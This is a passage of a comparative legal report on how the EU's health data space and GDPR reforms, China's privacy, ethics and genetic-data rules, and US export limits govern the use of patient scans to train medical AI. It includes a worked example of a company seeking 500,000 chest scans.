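These are legal limits, but an authority can miss them, as Findata's early backlog shows. A country can shorten the process for what the regulation calls trusted data holders, such as a hospital that runs its own secure environment. The hospital then assesses the application and makes a recommendation, but the access body still decides.

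Fees can include the hospital's costs but must be proportionate to the cost of providing the data, so a hospital cannot use this route to charge whatever the market will pay. The preamble also says that if a user improves a dataset, for instance by annotating it, the original holder should get the improved version free. Countries can set their own rules on this, so a company that pays radiologists to outline nodules may have to give the outlines to the hospitals.

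Users work only in the secure processing environment, which logs what they do. The access body checks every download and may release only non-personal data. The regulation therefore clearly lets a developer take out a table of accuracy scores but not the scans.

A trained model is a harder case. Its internal numbers are not patient records, but people can sometimes extract training examples from them. In a 2024 opinion, the EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. The access bodies will probably have to judge each model individually, and their decisions will matter a great deal to companies, which can't sell a detector that cannot leave the environment.

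A permit lasts up to ten years and can be extended once, for up to ten more. The access body must delete the data from the environment within six months of the permit's expiry. Users must publish their results within 18 months of finishing the work, with some exceptions. Access bodies must publish applications and permits, so rivals will be able to see what a company has asked for. Users who remove patient data from the environment or try to identify patients can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

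### The right to opt out

The regulation doesn't require patients' consent for secondary use, but patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can reverse that choice later. According to the preamble, EU law takes precedence over national ethics rules on consent. Ireland therefore could not use such a rule to block a permit for old CT scans. Countries can still add safeguards for genomic and other molecular data, and for data from wellness apps and biobanks.

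An opt-out affects only later permits. If an access body issues a permit in 2030 and the 63-year-old woman opts out in 2031, the company can keep using her scan until the permit expires in 2040, or in 2050 if the permit gets the full extension. If the hospital can no longer tell which scan is hers, it doesn't have to keep extra information just to honour her opt-out. Countries can also let public health bodies, and organisations acting for them, use data from people who have opted out if equivalent data can't be obtained another way. An ordinary commercial developer can't use this exception.

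### Dates and progress

The main rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029. They extend to genomes, other molecular data, clinical trials, research cohorts and data on social and environmental influences on health from 26 March 2031. Countries must tell the Commission which access bodies they have chosen by 26 March 2027. By the same date, the Commission must provide templates for applications and permits and set the security requirements for the secure environments.

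In late 2026 the system was still unfinished. The Commission had asked for comments on draft technical requirements for HealthData@EU, the network that will connect the national access bodies, according to forschungsdaten.info's *EU-Kommission*. It had also released an open-source version of the network's software, according to the Spanish Ministry of Health's *European Health Data Space (EEDS)* page. TEHDAS2, a project that helps countries prepare, had written non-binding guidance for access bodies on permitted and prohibited purposes. A November 2026 measure on sharing clinical records between countries, described in Redacción Médica's *Un paso más hacia la historia clínica única* (2026), is mainly about giving patients access to their own records.

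*The European Health Data Space moves European competitiveness from myth to market*, an October 2026 article from the European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies, describes Europe as "uniquely positioned" to lead the world in health data. The compulsory supply of data is a good reason to take this claim seriously, but the rules that would produce the advantage won't apply for more than two years. Developers also need usable data and enough computing power, in addition to a legal right of access.

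### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR itself. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify digital law. Three of its proposals could affect medical AI:

- A new Article 88c would confirm that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. Companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights and let people object, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*.
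- A new exception in Article 9 would cover health data and other sensitive data that end up in AI training sets, as ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains.
- A narrower definition of personal data would make it easier to treat coded records as falling outside the GDPR.

The data protection authorities objected most strongly to the new definition of personal data. In February 2026, EDPB and EDPS's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) urged lawmakers to reject it because it went beyond the Court of Justice's rulings and would significantly narrow the concept. The authorities thought the article on legitimate interest was unnecessary because companies could already use that basis in some cases. They welcomed the aim of an exception for "incidental and residual" sensitive data but wanted a clearer scope and more safeguards. They also supported a common definition of scientific research, which might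 help medical developers more than the AI provisions do.

The Council, which represents the member states, changed course several times. A draft of 15 April 2026 rejected Article 88c, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* that language on legitimate interest had returned by 21 May. In the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), compiled in June, Denmark found it "difficult to see any real simplification" for AI, partly because of the limits on sensitive data.

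The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026) and set it out in document ST 14756/2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data. A new Article 88 bis would allow companies to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent.

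The position is much narrower for health data. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, they may appear in training data only incidentally and as a residue, and companies may not collect them on purpose. A company that finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This would help a chatbot developer whose collected web pages include a few people's posts about their illnesses. It would not help a company that orders 500,000 chest scans, since the health data are the reason for the order. That company would have a clearer Article 6 basis but would still need to find an Article 9 exception elsewhere.

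The new Article 25a could be more useful. Under it, coded data would not be personal data for a third party that cannot identify the people behind them. If that party passed the data to someone who could, the GDPR would apply again. This would largely write *EDPS v SRB* into law and give buyers of coded scans more certainty, but the hospital would still need a legal ground.

The campaign group noyb called the Council's position "digital expropriation" and argued in *AI* (2026) that AI companies' interests would now generally override people's rights. Cornelißen reads the text as still requiring companies to weigh their interests against those rights. The dispute is mainly about ordinary personal data, such as old social media posts, and much less about hospital archives.

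None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, although noyb lists Germany as a supporter. In June, Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can start negotiating a final text with the Council only after that.

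### Ordering 500,000 scans in 2026 and in 2029

In 2026 the company's chances depend on where the three hospitals are. In Ireland it would need the patients' consent or a declaration from the national committee. In Germany the hospitals could study their own scans but would struggle to hand them over, so the company might do better to propose a joint project with the training done at the hospitals. A French company could use the standard procedure if its project were research in the public interest. The hospitals would then have to inform patients and exclude those who objected. In Finland the company would apply to Findata and work in a secure environment.

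Finnish hospitals would have to supply the data once Findata granted a permit, but hospitals in Ireland, Germany and France could refuse. A careful hospital has good reason to refuse, because it must make sure the disclosure is lawful and defend its legal analysis if a regulator disagrees.

From March 2029 the company could apply to its national access body instead. It would explain that the detector should find cancers earlier, that it needs scans linked to later biopsies and that anonymised data would not allow this link. If it got a permit, the three hospitals would have to supply the scans of patients who had not opted out. The access body could link the scans to the biopsies and replace the names with codes. The company would pay for this work, probably wait at least eight months and train its model inside the secure environment.

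Unlike an American company that buys de-identified scans, the European company could not take the scans away or resell them, and it would not own them or have an exclusive right to use them. But it could get access to the scans even if the hospitals would rather not share them, which HIPAA does not give the American company a way to do.

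## China: consent rules on paper and state-directed data sharing in practice

Chinese law gives companies fewer grounds than European law for training on identifiable patient records. It has no research exception and no legitimate-interest basis, so a hospital will usually need each patient's consent. But the Chinese government treats health data as an economic resource and wants hospitals to pool it for AI, and there is little public evidence that regulators punish developers who train without consent.

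### What the privacy law requires

China's main privacy law, the PIPL, took effect in November 2021 and covers companies, hospitals and government bodies. Article 13, as translated in DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021), allows the use of personal information on seven grounds:

1. The person consents.
2. The use is necessary for a contract with the person or for managing employees.
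3. The use is necessary to carry out a legal duty.
4. The use is necessary in a sudden public health incident, or in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or property.
5. The use is a reasonable part of news reporting or similar work in the public interest.
6. The information is already lawfully public.
7. Another law or administrative regulation allows the use.

A hospital can show a scan to its radiologist because it has agreed to treat the patient. But of the first six legal grounds, only consent covers using the scan to train a commercial nodule detector. The seventh covers other cases provided for in laws and regulations, but only the national legislature or the State Council, China's cabinet, can make these, so a health ministry can't create an exception on its own. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners, write in their guide *Healthcare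 AI 2025* that no current law exempts the secondary use of health data from consent or treats it as compatible with the original purpose.

The PIPL classes health information as sensitive, along with biometrics, bank accounts and location data. Anyone who handles it must have a specific purpose and a real need, protect it strictly, and obtain *separate consent*, which means agreement to one specific handling of the data, not bundled into a general policy. If the 63-year-old woman signs one admission form that covers treatment, billing and "research and development", her signature is probably not enough. Wang and colleagues explain that the rule is meant to stop organisations from mixing different purposes in one request.

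If the purpose changes, the hospital must ask her again. Before giving her scan to a company that will use it for its own purposes, the hospital must tell her the company's name and contact details, what the company will do with the scan and which data it will receive, and get her separate consent. Her consent to training a nodule detector would not cover a later heart-disease model or a sale to another developer. She can withdraw her consent. This does not make earlier training unlawful, but the company would normally have to delete its copy of her scan. The hospital can't refuse to treat her for saying no, unless it needs the data for the treatment.

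For serious violations the maximum fine is 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

### When patient data count as anonymised

The PIPL does not apply to anonymised data, which it defines as information that cannot identify a person and cannot be restored to a form that can. A scan labelled A-1047 does not meet this test while the hospital keeps the list matching codes to patients. Chinese law calls such a scan "de-identified" but, unlike US law, still treats it as personal information.

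It is unclear how a hospital could meet the test for detailed records. Zhang and colleagues found no legal standard for anonymising health data, and reported that developers combine several techniques to reduce the risk of re-identification to a level they consider acceptable. Even if the hospital destroys the list of codes, it still has the original scans and could match them to the company's copies. The law doesn't specify whether restoring the link must be impossible only for the company or for everyone, including the hospital. The EU's highest court dealt with a similar question in *EDPS v SRB*.

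A voluntary national standard from 2020 describes how to request health data from a hospital for secondary use. It covers only non-identifiable data and non-profit purposes, so companies can't rely on it to get data for commercial products.

### Data security, ethics review and AI rules

The Data Security Law, which took effect two months before the PIPL, covers data of all kinds, so it still applies to anonymised records. It imposes extra duties on holders of *important data*, the legal category for data whose leak or misuse could harm national security, the economy or public health. Zhang and colleagues expected that large collections of patient data might fall into this category once the government published a list for the health sector, which it had not done when they wrote. Holders would then have to assess the risks, report every year on how they handle the data and give it a higher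 grade of protection. Data protection failures under this law can bring fines of up to 2 million yuan, according to Zhang and colleagues.

The National Health Commission's *Measures for Ethical Review of Life Science and Medical Research* (2023) also require ethics review for research on patient records and experiments on people. A committee of at least seven members, including people from outside the institution, must normally give its opinion within 30 days of accepting an application. Researchers have to show where the data came from, tell participants how they will store and use the data, and get permission. They cannot disclose participants' personal information to a third party without authorisation.

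The rules on generative AI, which produces text or images, require developers of public services to train on data from lawful sources. The government softened the April 2023 draft before the rules took effect that August, and Han Kun Law Offices' *汉坤专递* (2023), a legal newsletter, found the final version more tolerant of the technology's immaturity. Developers must still keep records of where their data came from, such as contracts or users' authorisations. A chatbot that answers patients' questions would fall under these rules, but software that only marks nodules on a scan for a radiologist probably would not.

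The nodule detector has to meet the rules on medical devices instead. As Zhang and colleagues describe them, the training data should come from several hospitals and regions and from different makes of scanner, and the developer must be able to trace the data's source. The device's registration application must also include an ethics committee's approval for collecting the data. Without that approval, a company could train a model but would have trouble registering it for sale.

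### Comparison with American and European law

| Question | US (HIPAA) | EU (GDPR) | China (PIPL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can researchers use identifiable records without consent? | Yes, with an ethics board's waiver | Yes, where EU or national law provides a basis and safeguards | There is no general exception |
| Can a company rely on its legitimate interests? | HIPAA has no such test | Yes, but it also needs an exception for health data | No |
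| Does the law cover coded records? | No, if the hospital has de-identified them to HIPAA's standard | Yes for the hospital, perhaps not for the recipient | Yes, unless they count as anonymised |
| Does a hospital need consent to give a company coded scans? | No, if they are de-identified | It depends on the country | Yes, and the request must name the company |

The third row matters most for the comparison with the US. An American hospital can sell coded scans, but a Chinese hospital that did so would be sharing sensitive personal information.

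The gap with Europe is smaller, because much of Europe's flexibility also comes from separate laws, such as Germany's. China's legislature could create a similar research exception under Article 13. Wang and colleagues judged the PIPL's emergency exception narrower than the GDPR's public-health exception. They also thought that uncertainty about the rules had led more organisations to ask for consent because it was safer.

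They also criticised Chinese law as general and hard to apply, and considered its protection of health information in AI rather weak. The PIPL mostly sets principles and has nothing like HIPAA's detailed tests. Vague rules can deter cautious hospitals while leaving bolder ones room to act. Going by the text alone, it would be wrong to call China's rules looser, at least for identifiable and coded records.

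### Public hospitals and their partners

Most Chinese patients get hospital care from public hospitals, whose leaders answer to the government. This could make sharing easier, since an official who wants a project to succeed can put pressure on a hospital director. But the PIPL gives companies no right to demand records, and separate cybersecurity rules require hospitals to approve any external sharing. It would take evidence of specific transfers to show that the state simply hands hospital data to companies.

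There is good evidence that Chinese AI companies and hospitals cooperate closely. Zhang and colleagues list a joint laboratory set up by the AI company SenseTime and West China Hospital, and another set up in 2016 by iFLYTEK and Anhui Provincial Hospital. They also report that Xijing Hospital in Xi'an worked with DeepSeek on a clinical assistant trained on real medical records. They do not say how many records were used or whether the patients consented, so these examples do not show that the cooperation takes place under looser rules.

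Under the PIPL, a hospital needs patients' separate consent to pass their data to an independent user, but not to a company working on the hospital's behalf. The hospital and the company must sign an agreement that sets out the purpose, method and time limit, and the company cannot use the data for anything else. Google had a similar arrangement with Ascension in the US. The hospital still needs a legal ground for using the data to train a model, and a company that keeps the model to sell elsewhere would find it hard to argue that it was only working for the hospital.

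Chinese government bodies can handle personal information without consent to carry out their legal duties, though they must stay within their powers and normally have to inform people. A health authority can collect records to track an epidemic, but this does not automatically allow it to pass them to a company. Reports of mass biometric collection in Xinjiang and Tibet concern the state's own use of data, not commercial medical AI.

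### Consent at admission

A hospital could ask every new patient for *broad consent*, which means agreeing to a general type of future research use before anyone has planned a particular study. This would be much cheaper than tracing patients years later, and a hospital that started in 2022 could by now have a large archive of scans with signed forms.

The law requires separate consent to be specific. A clearly worded research form with its own signature is more likely to be valid than a line in the admission papers, but it probably can't name a company the hospital has not yet dealt with.

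Scholars also doubt that patients understand what they sign. Jia and Zhao, in *Ethical and Legal Governance of Generative AI in Chinese Healthcare*, argue that the electronic agreements in health apps are long and confusing and that most people do not read them carefully. Wang and Liu, in *Regulatory Failure and Improvement Pathways for Sharing Chinese Personal Genome Data*, accuse consumer gene-testing companies of using easily obtained consent and ineffective anonymisation to gain ownership or control of customers' genomes. Both criticisms are plausible, but people skip privacy policies in every country. The criticisms are also about apps and gene tests, so they don't establish how often Chinese hospitals use broad consent or how many patients refuse it.

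### Exemptions from ethics review

Article 32 of the 2023 ethics measures exempts some studies from ethics review. *Reflection and Practice on Exemption from Ethical Review* (2023) called this a breakthrough because China's ethics rules had never included such an exemption. The exemption covers four types of research, including studies of anonymised or lawfully public data. According to *Challenges and Implementation Suggestions for Exemption from Ethical Review*, the aim was to reduce the burden on researchers, and committees could then spend more time on high-risk projects.

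The exemption from ethics review is of little use to companies, because the research must not harm anyone or involve sensitive personal information or commercial interests. A university team that studies anonymised scans for a journal article might qualify, but a company that plans to sell a detector almost certainly would not. The exemption also doesn't remove the need for consent under the PIPL, because Article 13 requires a law or regulation for that, and the measures are only a ministry document, which ranks below both.

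### Data as a factor of production

Government policy encourages uses of health data that the privacy law restricts. The State Council described health data as "important foundational strategic resources" in 2016, and in 2020 it named data as a fifth factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology, according to the Atlantic Council. By this reasoning, unused hospital records are a wasted economic resource, much like idle land.

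A central policy document of December 2022 applied the idea to public data, including data that public institutions produce while providing services. Under the slogan "usable but not visible", it encouraged institutions to offer models and other products based on the data while keeping the raw records where they are. The approach resembles the European secure processing environment, but the EU has put its version in a binding regulation.

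In November 2025, the National Health Commission and four other agencies published guidelines on "AI Plus" health care. The agencies want high-quality health datasets, *trusted data spaces*, and AI models for particular diseases and specialties by 2027. A trusted data space is a shared platform where organisations can use each other's data under agreed rules, with software that controls and records each use. The National Data Administration had already set a target of more than 100 such spaces across all sectors by 2028.

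These plans could help developers considerably, for example by providing scans from several hospitals already labelled and in one format. But setting a target for 2027 doesn't guarantee that the data will be available, and many hospitals' record systems still don't connect with each other. The plans also don't change the grounds in Article 13, so using identifiable scans from a data space still requires a legal basis.

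Local governments have gone further in building facilities. Beijing has an AI Data Training Base, which offers developers large datasets, computing power and help with compliance under a regulatory sandbox, a trial scheme in which officials closely supervise new practices. Zhang and colleagues call it China's first successful AI sandbox and say that Shanghai and Shenzhen are testing similar approaches. They discuss AI in general and don't report how many patient records the base contains.

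Several cities also run data exchanges, where companies can buy datasets or access to them. The Data Security Law requires an exchange to ask sellers where their data came from, check the identity of both parties and keep records. An exchange can make it easier to find a seller and agree on a price, but listing unlawfully obtained records there doesn't make them lawful. The number of health products on an exchange is a poor measure of access to patient data, since a product may be statistics or a checking service, with no scans.

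### The 2026 guidelines on genomes and imaging

In 2026, two subcommittees of China's national science and technology ethics committee published guidelines directly relevant to medical AI. The first set, released in May, covers human genetic data, including DNA sequences and data on which genes are active. *Ethical Guidelines to Regulate Human Genetic Data Research* (Xu, Liu and Li, 2026) reports that researchers must follow legal procedures for informed consent and use data that are lawful, accurate and fully traceable.

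The May guidelines also support data reuse. They recognise broad consent and *dynamic consent*, in which participants can update their choices over time, according to *China Strengthens Oversight of Human Genetic Data Through New Ethical Guidelines* (2026) by the consultancy Cisema. They encourage databases to give researchers different levels of access to de-identified genetic data. Cisema stresses that the guidelines create no new legal duties, so their support for broad consent does not settle whether it satisfies the PIPL.

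China's special rules for human genetic resources do not cover CT scans. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *人类遗传资源管理条例实施细则* (2023), which sets out those rules in detail, excludes clinical data, images, and protein and metabolic data. A developer that links scans to patients' genomes would have to follow the rules for the genomes, including the controls on foreign access.

The August guidelines cover AI research on medical images. Xinhua reported their consent requirement but not an important exception to it. The full text, the Ministry of Science and Technology's *人工智能医学影像研究伦理指引*, calls for written consent but allows an ethics committee to waive it for existing images if three conditions hold:

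- The people who provided the data have already signed a consent form.
- The images are anonymised.
- The committee confirms that the project meets the 2023 ethics measures.

The guidelines do not specify what the earlier form had to cover, and ethics committees may well give different answers. A hospital could use a large part of its archive if a form about the scan itself is enough, but if the patient must have agreed to research, the exception helps only hospitals that have been collecting research consent for years.

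The guidelines are stricter about sharing. Before a hospital gives images to a technical team or another third party for research, it must process the sensitive information so that nobody can identify the patient, directly or indirectly, or undo the processing. Replacing a name with a code would not meet this standard. Under the guidelines, ethics committees must also check that the source of the data is lawful and that the provider has formally authorised its use.

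The imaging guidelines are advisory, like the genetic ones, but an ethics committee would need a good reason to ignore them. Device registration requires ethics approval for collecting the data, so the guidelines could influence a company more than their legal status suggests.

### How strictly China enforces the rules

Chinese regulators can punish companies severely. In 2022 the internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan for offences that included illegally collecting personal information. The known penalties in health are much smaller and mostly concern data security. In June 2023 the authorities fined a Beijing developer of gene-analysis software because its poor security had put 19.1 gigabytes of genetic data at risk of leaking. Zhang and colleagues found no publicly reported regulatory action specific to health care AI as of 2025.

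The lack of reported cases is hard to interpret. Developers may be complying, regulators may be settling problems privately, or unlawful training may be going unpunished. Wang and colleagues favoured the last explanation for privacy law in general, calling that law "fragmented, vague, and poorly enforced", but they were writing in 2022, less than a year after the PIPL took effect.

A search of China Judgments Online, the official database of court decisions, found 1,800 privacy cases, of which 46 were disputes with medical institutions. Most of the 46 were about whether staff had disclosed a patient's records without consent. The database is incomplete, so there were probably more, but these cases show that patients can take hospitals to court over privacy. Chinese courts also concluded 4,098 criminal cases involving personal information in 2021, 60.2% more than the year before. These included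 the theft and sale of patient data, which is very different from a hospital's research agreement with a developer.

Two precedents on bundled consent come from outside medicine. The Supreme People's Court's 2021 rules on facial recognition bar judges from accepting consent that a company bundled with other permissions. In 2023 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a foreign hotel group that had sent a guest's details abroad. The court accepted that the group needed to share some details to make the booking, but held that ticking a box to accept a general privacy policy was not separate consent to marketing. A judge could apply the same reasoning to a hospital admission form that mentions AI research in passing.

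Lawyers who advise Chinese health companies describe consent as a serious obstacle. Medical Dialogues' *AI raises data compliance concerns in China's healthcare* reports that Alan Zhou of Global Law Office considers sourcing data lawfully a core difficulty for medical AI and says enforcement of the PIPL's consent rules is intensifying. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that getting consent for secondary use may not be feasible. Lawyers have a commercial reason to stress legal risk, but their accounts fit the text of the law and are hard to reconcile with the "unfettered access" that Topol and Lee described in 2019.

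### Ordering 500,000 scans in China

A Chinese company that wants 500,000 chest scans could ask the three hospitals to contact every patient. Each request would have to name the company and explain the nodule detector. As in the US and Europe, this is impractical for an archive that goes back many years. Asking for consent would work better with new patients, who could sign a separate research form when they come for a scan.

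The more realistic plan is to anonymise the archive. The hospitals would first match the scans to later biopsies, because they could not do so after anonymisation. They would then remove names and other identifying details from the headers, images and reports, and destroy the codes. The company would still have to accept some legal risk, because there is no official standard for when 500,000 scans with detailed reports are anonymous enough.

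Each hospital's ethics committee would probably have to review the project, because the exemption in the 2023 measures excludes commercial research. Under the August guidelines, the committees could waive consent only for patients who had already signed a form. If one committee accepted ordinary hospital forms and another required research consent, the company might get most of the first hospital's scans and very few of the second's.

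The company could also propose a joint project and train the model on the hospitals' own computers. This would reduce the risk of a leak and might suit hospitals that don't want to release their archives, but it would not solve the consent problem if the scans remained identifiable. A local data space might eventually offer the same arrangement with scans from more hospitals in a common format.

The company could move quickly if the hospitals cooperated and the ethics committees were flexible. Ethics review has a 30-day limit, while the European permit process normally allows eight months, although preparing the scans would take additional time. If the hospitals refused, the company would have no legal right to the scans, but it could ask local officials to help persuade them.

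## Rules on data that cross borders

A country's advantage in patient data lasts only while foreign rivals cannot train on the same data. If an American company could buy 500,000 chest scans from Chinese hospitals, looser rules in China would help it as much as they help its Chinese competitors. China, the US and the EU all restrict exports of health data, but the gaps in their rules differ.

These restrictions apply mainly to the records. A company can train a model in its own country and publish it, and rivals abroad can then build on it without seeing the records it was trained on. Some methods also let hospitals in several countries jointly train a model without moving their records.

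### Three routes out of China

A Chinese hospital that wants to send patient records abroad normally needs each patient's separate consent to the export. It must also use one of three procedures:

- In a *security assessment*, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, examines the transfer and its risks to patients and national security.
- Under a *standard contract*, the hospital and the foreign recipient sign the CAC's official text and file it with the provincial regulator, along with an assessment of the privacy risks.
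- For *certification*, a body that the CAC recognises checks how the exporter protects personal information.

The choice depends mostly on how many people's data the exporter has sent abroad since 1 January. The CAC set the current thresholds in March 2024, and Morgan Lewis' *Strategic Compliance* (2026) explains how they work:

| People whose data have gone abroad this year | Sensitive information, including health records | Other personal information |
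|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10,000 | Contract or certification | No procedure |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | Security assessment | No procedure |
| 100,000 to 999,999 | Security assessment | Contract or certification |
| 1 million or more | Security assessment | Security assessment |

A successful assessment is valid for three years, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Facilitating and Regulating Cross-border Data Flow* (2024). Morgan Lewis warns that the process can take several months.

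If the 500,000 scans came from 500,000 patients, the American company's order would be 50 times the threshold for an assessment. Three hospitals that each stayed just under 10,000 patients a year would need about 17 years to send all the scans. Replacing names with codes would not avoid the assessment, because coded scans still count as personal information in China.

An exporter of *important data* needs an assessment, no matter how few people the data describe. Since March 2024, exporters have had to apply on this ground only if the authorities have told them that their data are important or have publicly designated the data as such. This reduced some of the uncertainty, but the Atlantic Council considers AI training sets and linked databases from several hospitals more likely than other health data to count as important. Fully anonymised scans would not count towards the thresholds in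 the table, but they could still be important data. A large public hospital may also count as an operator of critical infrastructure, and such operators generally need an assessment to export any personal information.

The CAC does approve some exports. In January 2023 it cleared its first transfer under the assessment system, for a cancer study by Beijing Friendship Hospital and Amsterdam University Medical Center. Free trade zones can also publish *negative lists*, which name the data that still need one of the three procedures and let other data leave without them. The Atlantic Council calls the result "managed openness" and expects more such lists. But it finds that approved projects usually have a strong Chinese partner, so the Amsterdam approval is weak evidence that a foreign company could export a commercial training set.

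### Genomes and biological samples

China's controls on human genetic resources are older and stricter. The government has required approval for foreign projects since 1998. Regulations from 2019 bar foreign organisations, and companies they control, from collecting or storing Chinese samples and gene data in China or sending them abroad. Nye and Sun, in *Beijing’s Asymmetric Securitization of Genomic Data*, put the maximum fine for a foreign organisation under the Biosecurity Law at 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million).

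A foreign company can still do research on Chinese genomes with a Chinese partner. The partner must take a substantial part in the work, have full access to the data and keep a copy, and the two must jointly own any resulting patents. Physical samples need government approval before they leave the country. The Chinese partner generally has to report transfers of gene data in advance and give the government a backup.

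These controls slow research. Caixin Global's *China Set to Ease Controls on Genetic Resources* (2024) reported that tighter supervision over the previous decade had made approvals take about three months longer than in other countries.

In May 2026 the National Health Commission, which had taken over the system from the Ministry of Science and Technology, proposed new detailed rules. The draft excluded ordinary clinical and imaging data, as the ministry had already done in 2023, though Morgan Lewis described the exclusion as a major relaxation. The commission was stricter than the ministry in one respect, because its draft covered disease information linked to a gene sequence and excluded only "purely" clinical or imaging data. A chest scan on its own would be outside the rules, but a scan linked to the same patient's genome might not be, which matters to companies whose models combine the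 two.

The draft did relax other rules. Gu, Zheng and colleagues, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, highlight three changes:

- A company would count as foreign only if foreigners held at least 50% of its equity. The 2023 rules also covered companies that foreigners controlled through contracts or veto rights.
- Large population studies would need approval to collect samples from 10,000 people, up from 3,000.
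- Officials would normally confirm some international clinical trials on the day they received the filing, as long as no genetic information left the country.

Morgan Lewis adds that the draft appeared to drop a separate security review for sensitive data, such as sequences from more than 500 people.

Under a new procedure for publishing research, scientists could meet their duty to report gene data by depositing the data in a state database, the China National Center for Bioinformation, before publishing a paper or presenting at a conference. Gu and colleagues saw this as a simplification, because the existing procedure can take one to two weeks, while Nye and Sun saw it as a way to build up a central state collection. Both readings are reasonable, since the change would save scientists time and give the state a copy of what they disclose.

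The Commission published the final rules on 11 November 2026, and they took effect the same day. Xinhua's *China issues revised rules on management of human genetic resources* (2026) reports that they keep the ban on foreign collection and storage and still require approval for international research. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language summary, they also simplify the procedures for sending gene data abroad and include fast-track approvals. Foreign developers still cannot build their own collection of Chinese genomes, although the May proposals had led some lawyers to expect a broad opening.

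### American limits on sales to China

Until 2024, US federal law did little to stop Chinese companies from buying the same de-identified scans that American companies could buy. That year, Congress barred data brokers from selling Americans' identifiable sensitive data to China and three other countries, but the ban did not clearly cover de-identified hospital records.

The Justice Department closed most of this gap with its rule on bulk sensitive data, which took effect on 8 April 2025. It covers six "countries of concern": China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rule applies once a company's transactions over 12 months involve more than a set number of Americans:

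| Type of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | More than 100 people |
| Other molecular data, such as proteins or gene activity | More than 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | More than 1,000 people |
| Precise location | More than 1,000 devices |
| Health records | More than 10,000 people |
| Financial records | More than 10,000 people |

If a dataset combines several types of data, the lowest threshold applies, so 101 scans linked to genomes would exceed it. Above the threshold, an American hospital cannot sell or license the data to a buyer in China, or to a foreign company that is at least half Chinese-owned. The ban applies even if the hospital removes names, replaces them with codes or encrypts the file.

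A US hospital that could legally sell 500,000 chest scans to a company in Boston could not legally sell them to one in Beijing. It could sell them to a company in Berlin only if the contract forbade resale to China. A Chinese company's American subsidiary could also buy the scans, but it generally could not pass them on to its parent.

The rule also covers some trained models. In one of its examples, an American subsidiary of a company from a country of concern trains a chatbot on bulk health data, and the chatbot can reproduce those data when prompted. The subsidiary may not license the chatbot to its parent company. A nodule detector that returns only a nodule's position would be much less likely to reproduce its training data.

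The sales ban covers commercial deals, so it does not stop a scientist from sharing health records with a Chinese colleague for a joint paper if no payment is involved. The rule also exempts federally funded research and many clinical trials. American hospitals that follow federal security requirements can hire Chinese suppliers or staff who would have access to health records, but not those who would have access to genomes.

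The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, itself dealt with part of the research exemption. Its *controlled-access* repositories hold detailed genetic and health data, which scientists can use only after NIH approves their project. On 4 April 2025, NIH closed these repositories to institutions in the same six countries. In October, it added a security policy for blood, tissue and other samples. The policy covers all samples from Americans that researchers collect, store, use or distribute with NIH funding, according to PolicyRisk's *NIH Locks Down Blood and Tissue from Sneaky Foreign Spies* (2025).

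According to Nye and Sun, the Food and Drug Administration also stopped new trials in June 2025 that involved sending patients' cells to China or another hostile country for genetic engineering. They stress that American controls apply to a few countries, while China's apply to all foreigners.

### European transfers

The GDPR lets a hospital send personal data outside Europe if the European Commission has found that the destination protects privacy adequately. The Commission has made no such finding for China. Its 2023 finding for the US covers only American organisations that certify their compliance with an agreed set of privacy principles. Many non-profit hospitals and universities cannot certify because only organisations that certain federal regulators oversee are eligible.

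Without an adequacy finding, the hospital can sign a standard contract with the recipient. It must then check whether the destination's laws, such as those on government access to data, would undermine the contract. This is difficult when the destination is China. In May 2025 Ireland's privacy regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because it had not shown that European users' data were adequately protected when staff in China viewed them remotely. Storing the data on a secure computer in Europe would therefore not solve the problem if a developer's engineers could log in from Shanghai.

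The European Health Data Space regulation generally requires access bodies and secure processing environments to keep personal health data in the EU or in a country whose data protection the EU has found adequate. Member states can add further conditions on transfers. Non-personal data may also face restrictions if someone outside the EU could plausibly identify the people they describe.

From March 2035, countries outside the EU can ask to join HealthData@EU, the network of national access bodies. They must first meet the regulation's requirements and give EU users equivalent access to the countries' health data. China would have to change its data-export rules substantially to qualify. The US would also have trouble, because it has no public authority that can order hospitals to share their records.

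China's rules have also discouraged European cooperation. In April 2025 major European research funders paused over China's data-protection rules, according to a Reuters report cited by the Atlantic Council. A European funder has little reason to pay for a joint study that cannot bring its results back to Europe. The Chinese hospital keeps its data but loses a partner and possibly the chance to test a model on European patients.

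### When data leave approved channels

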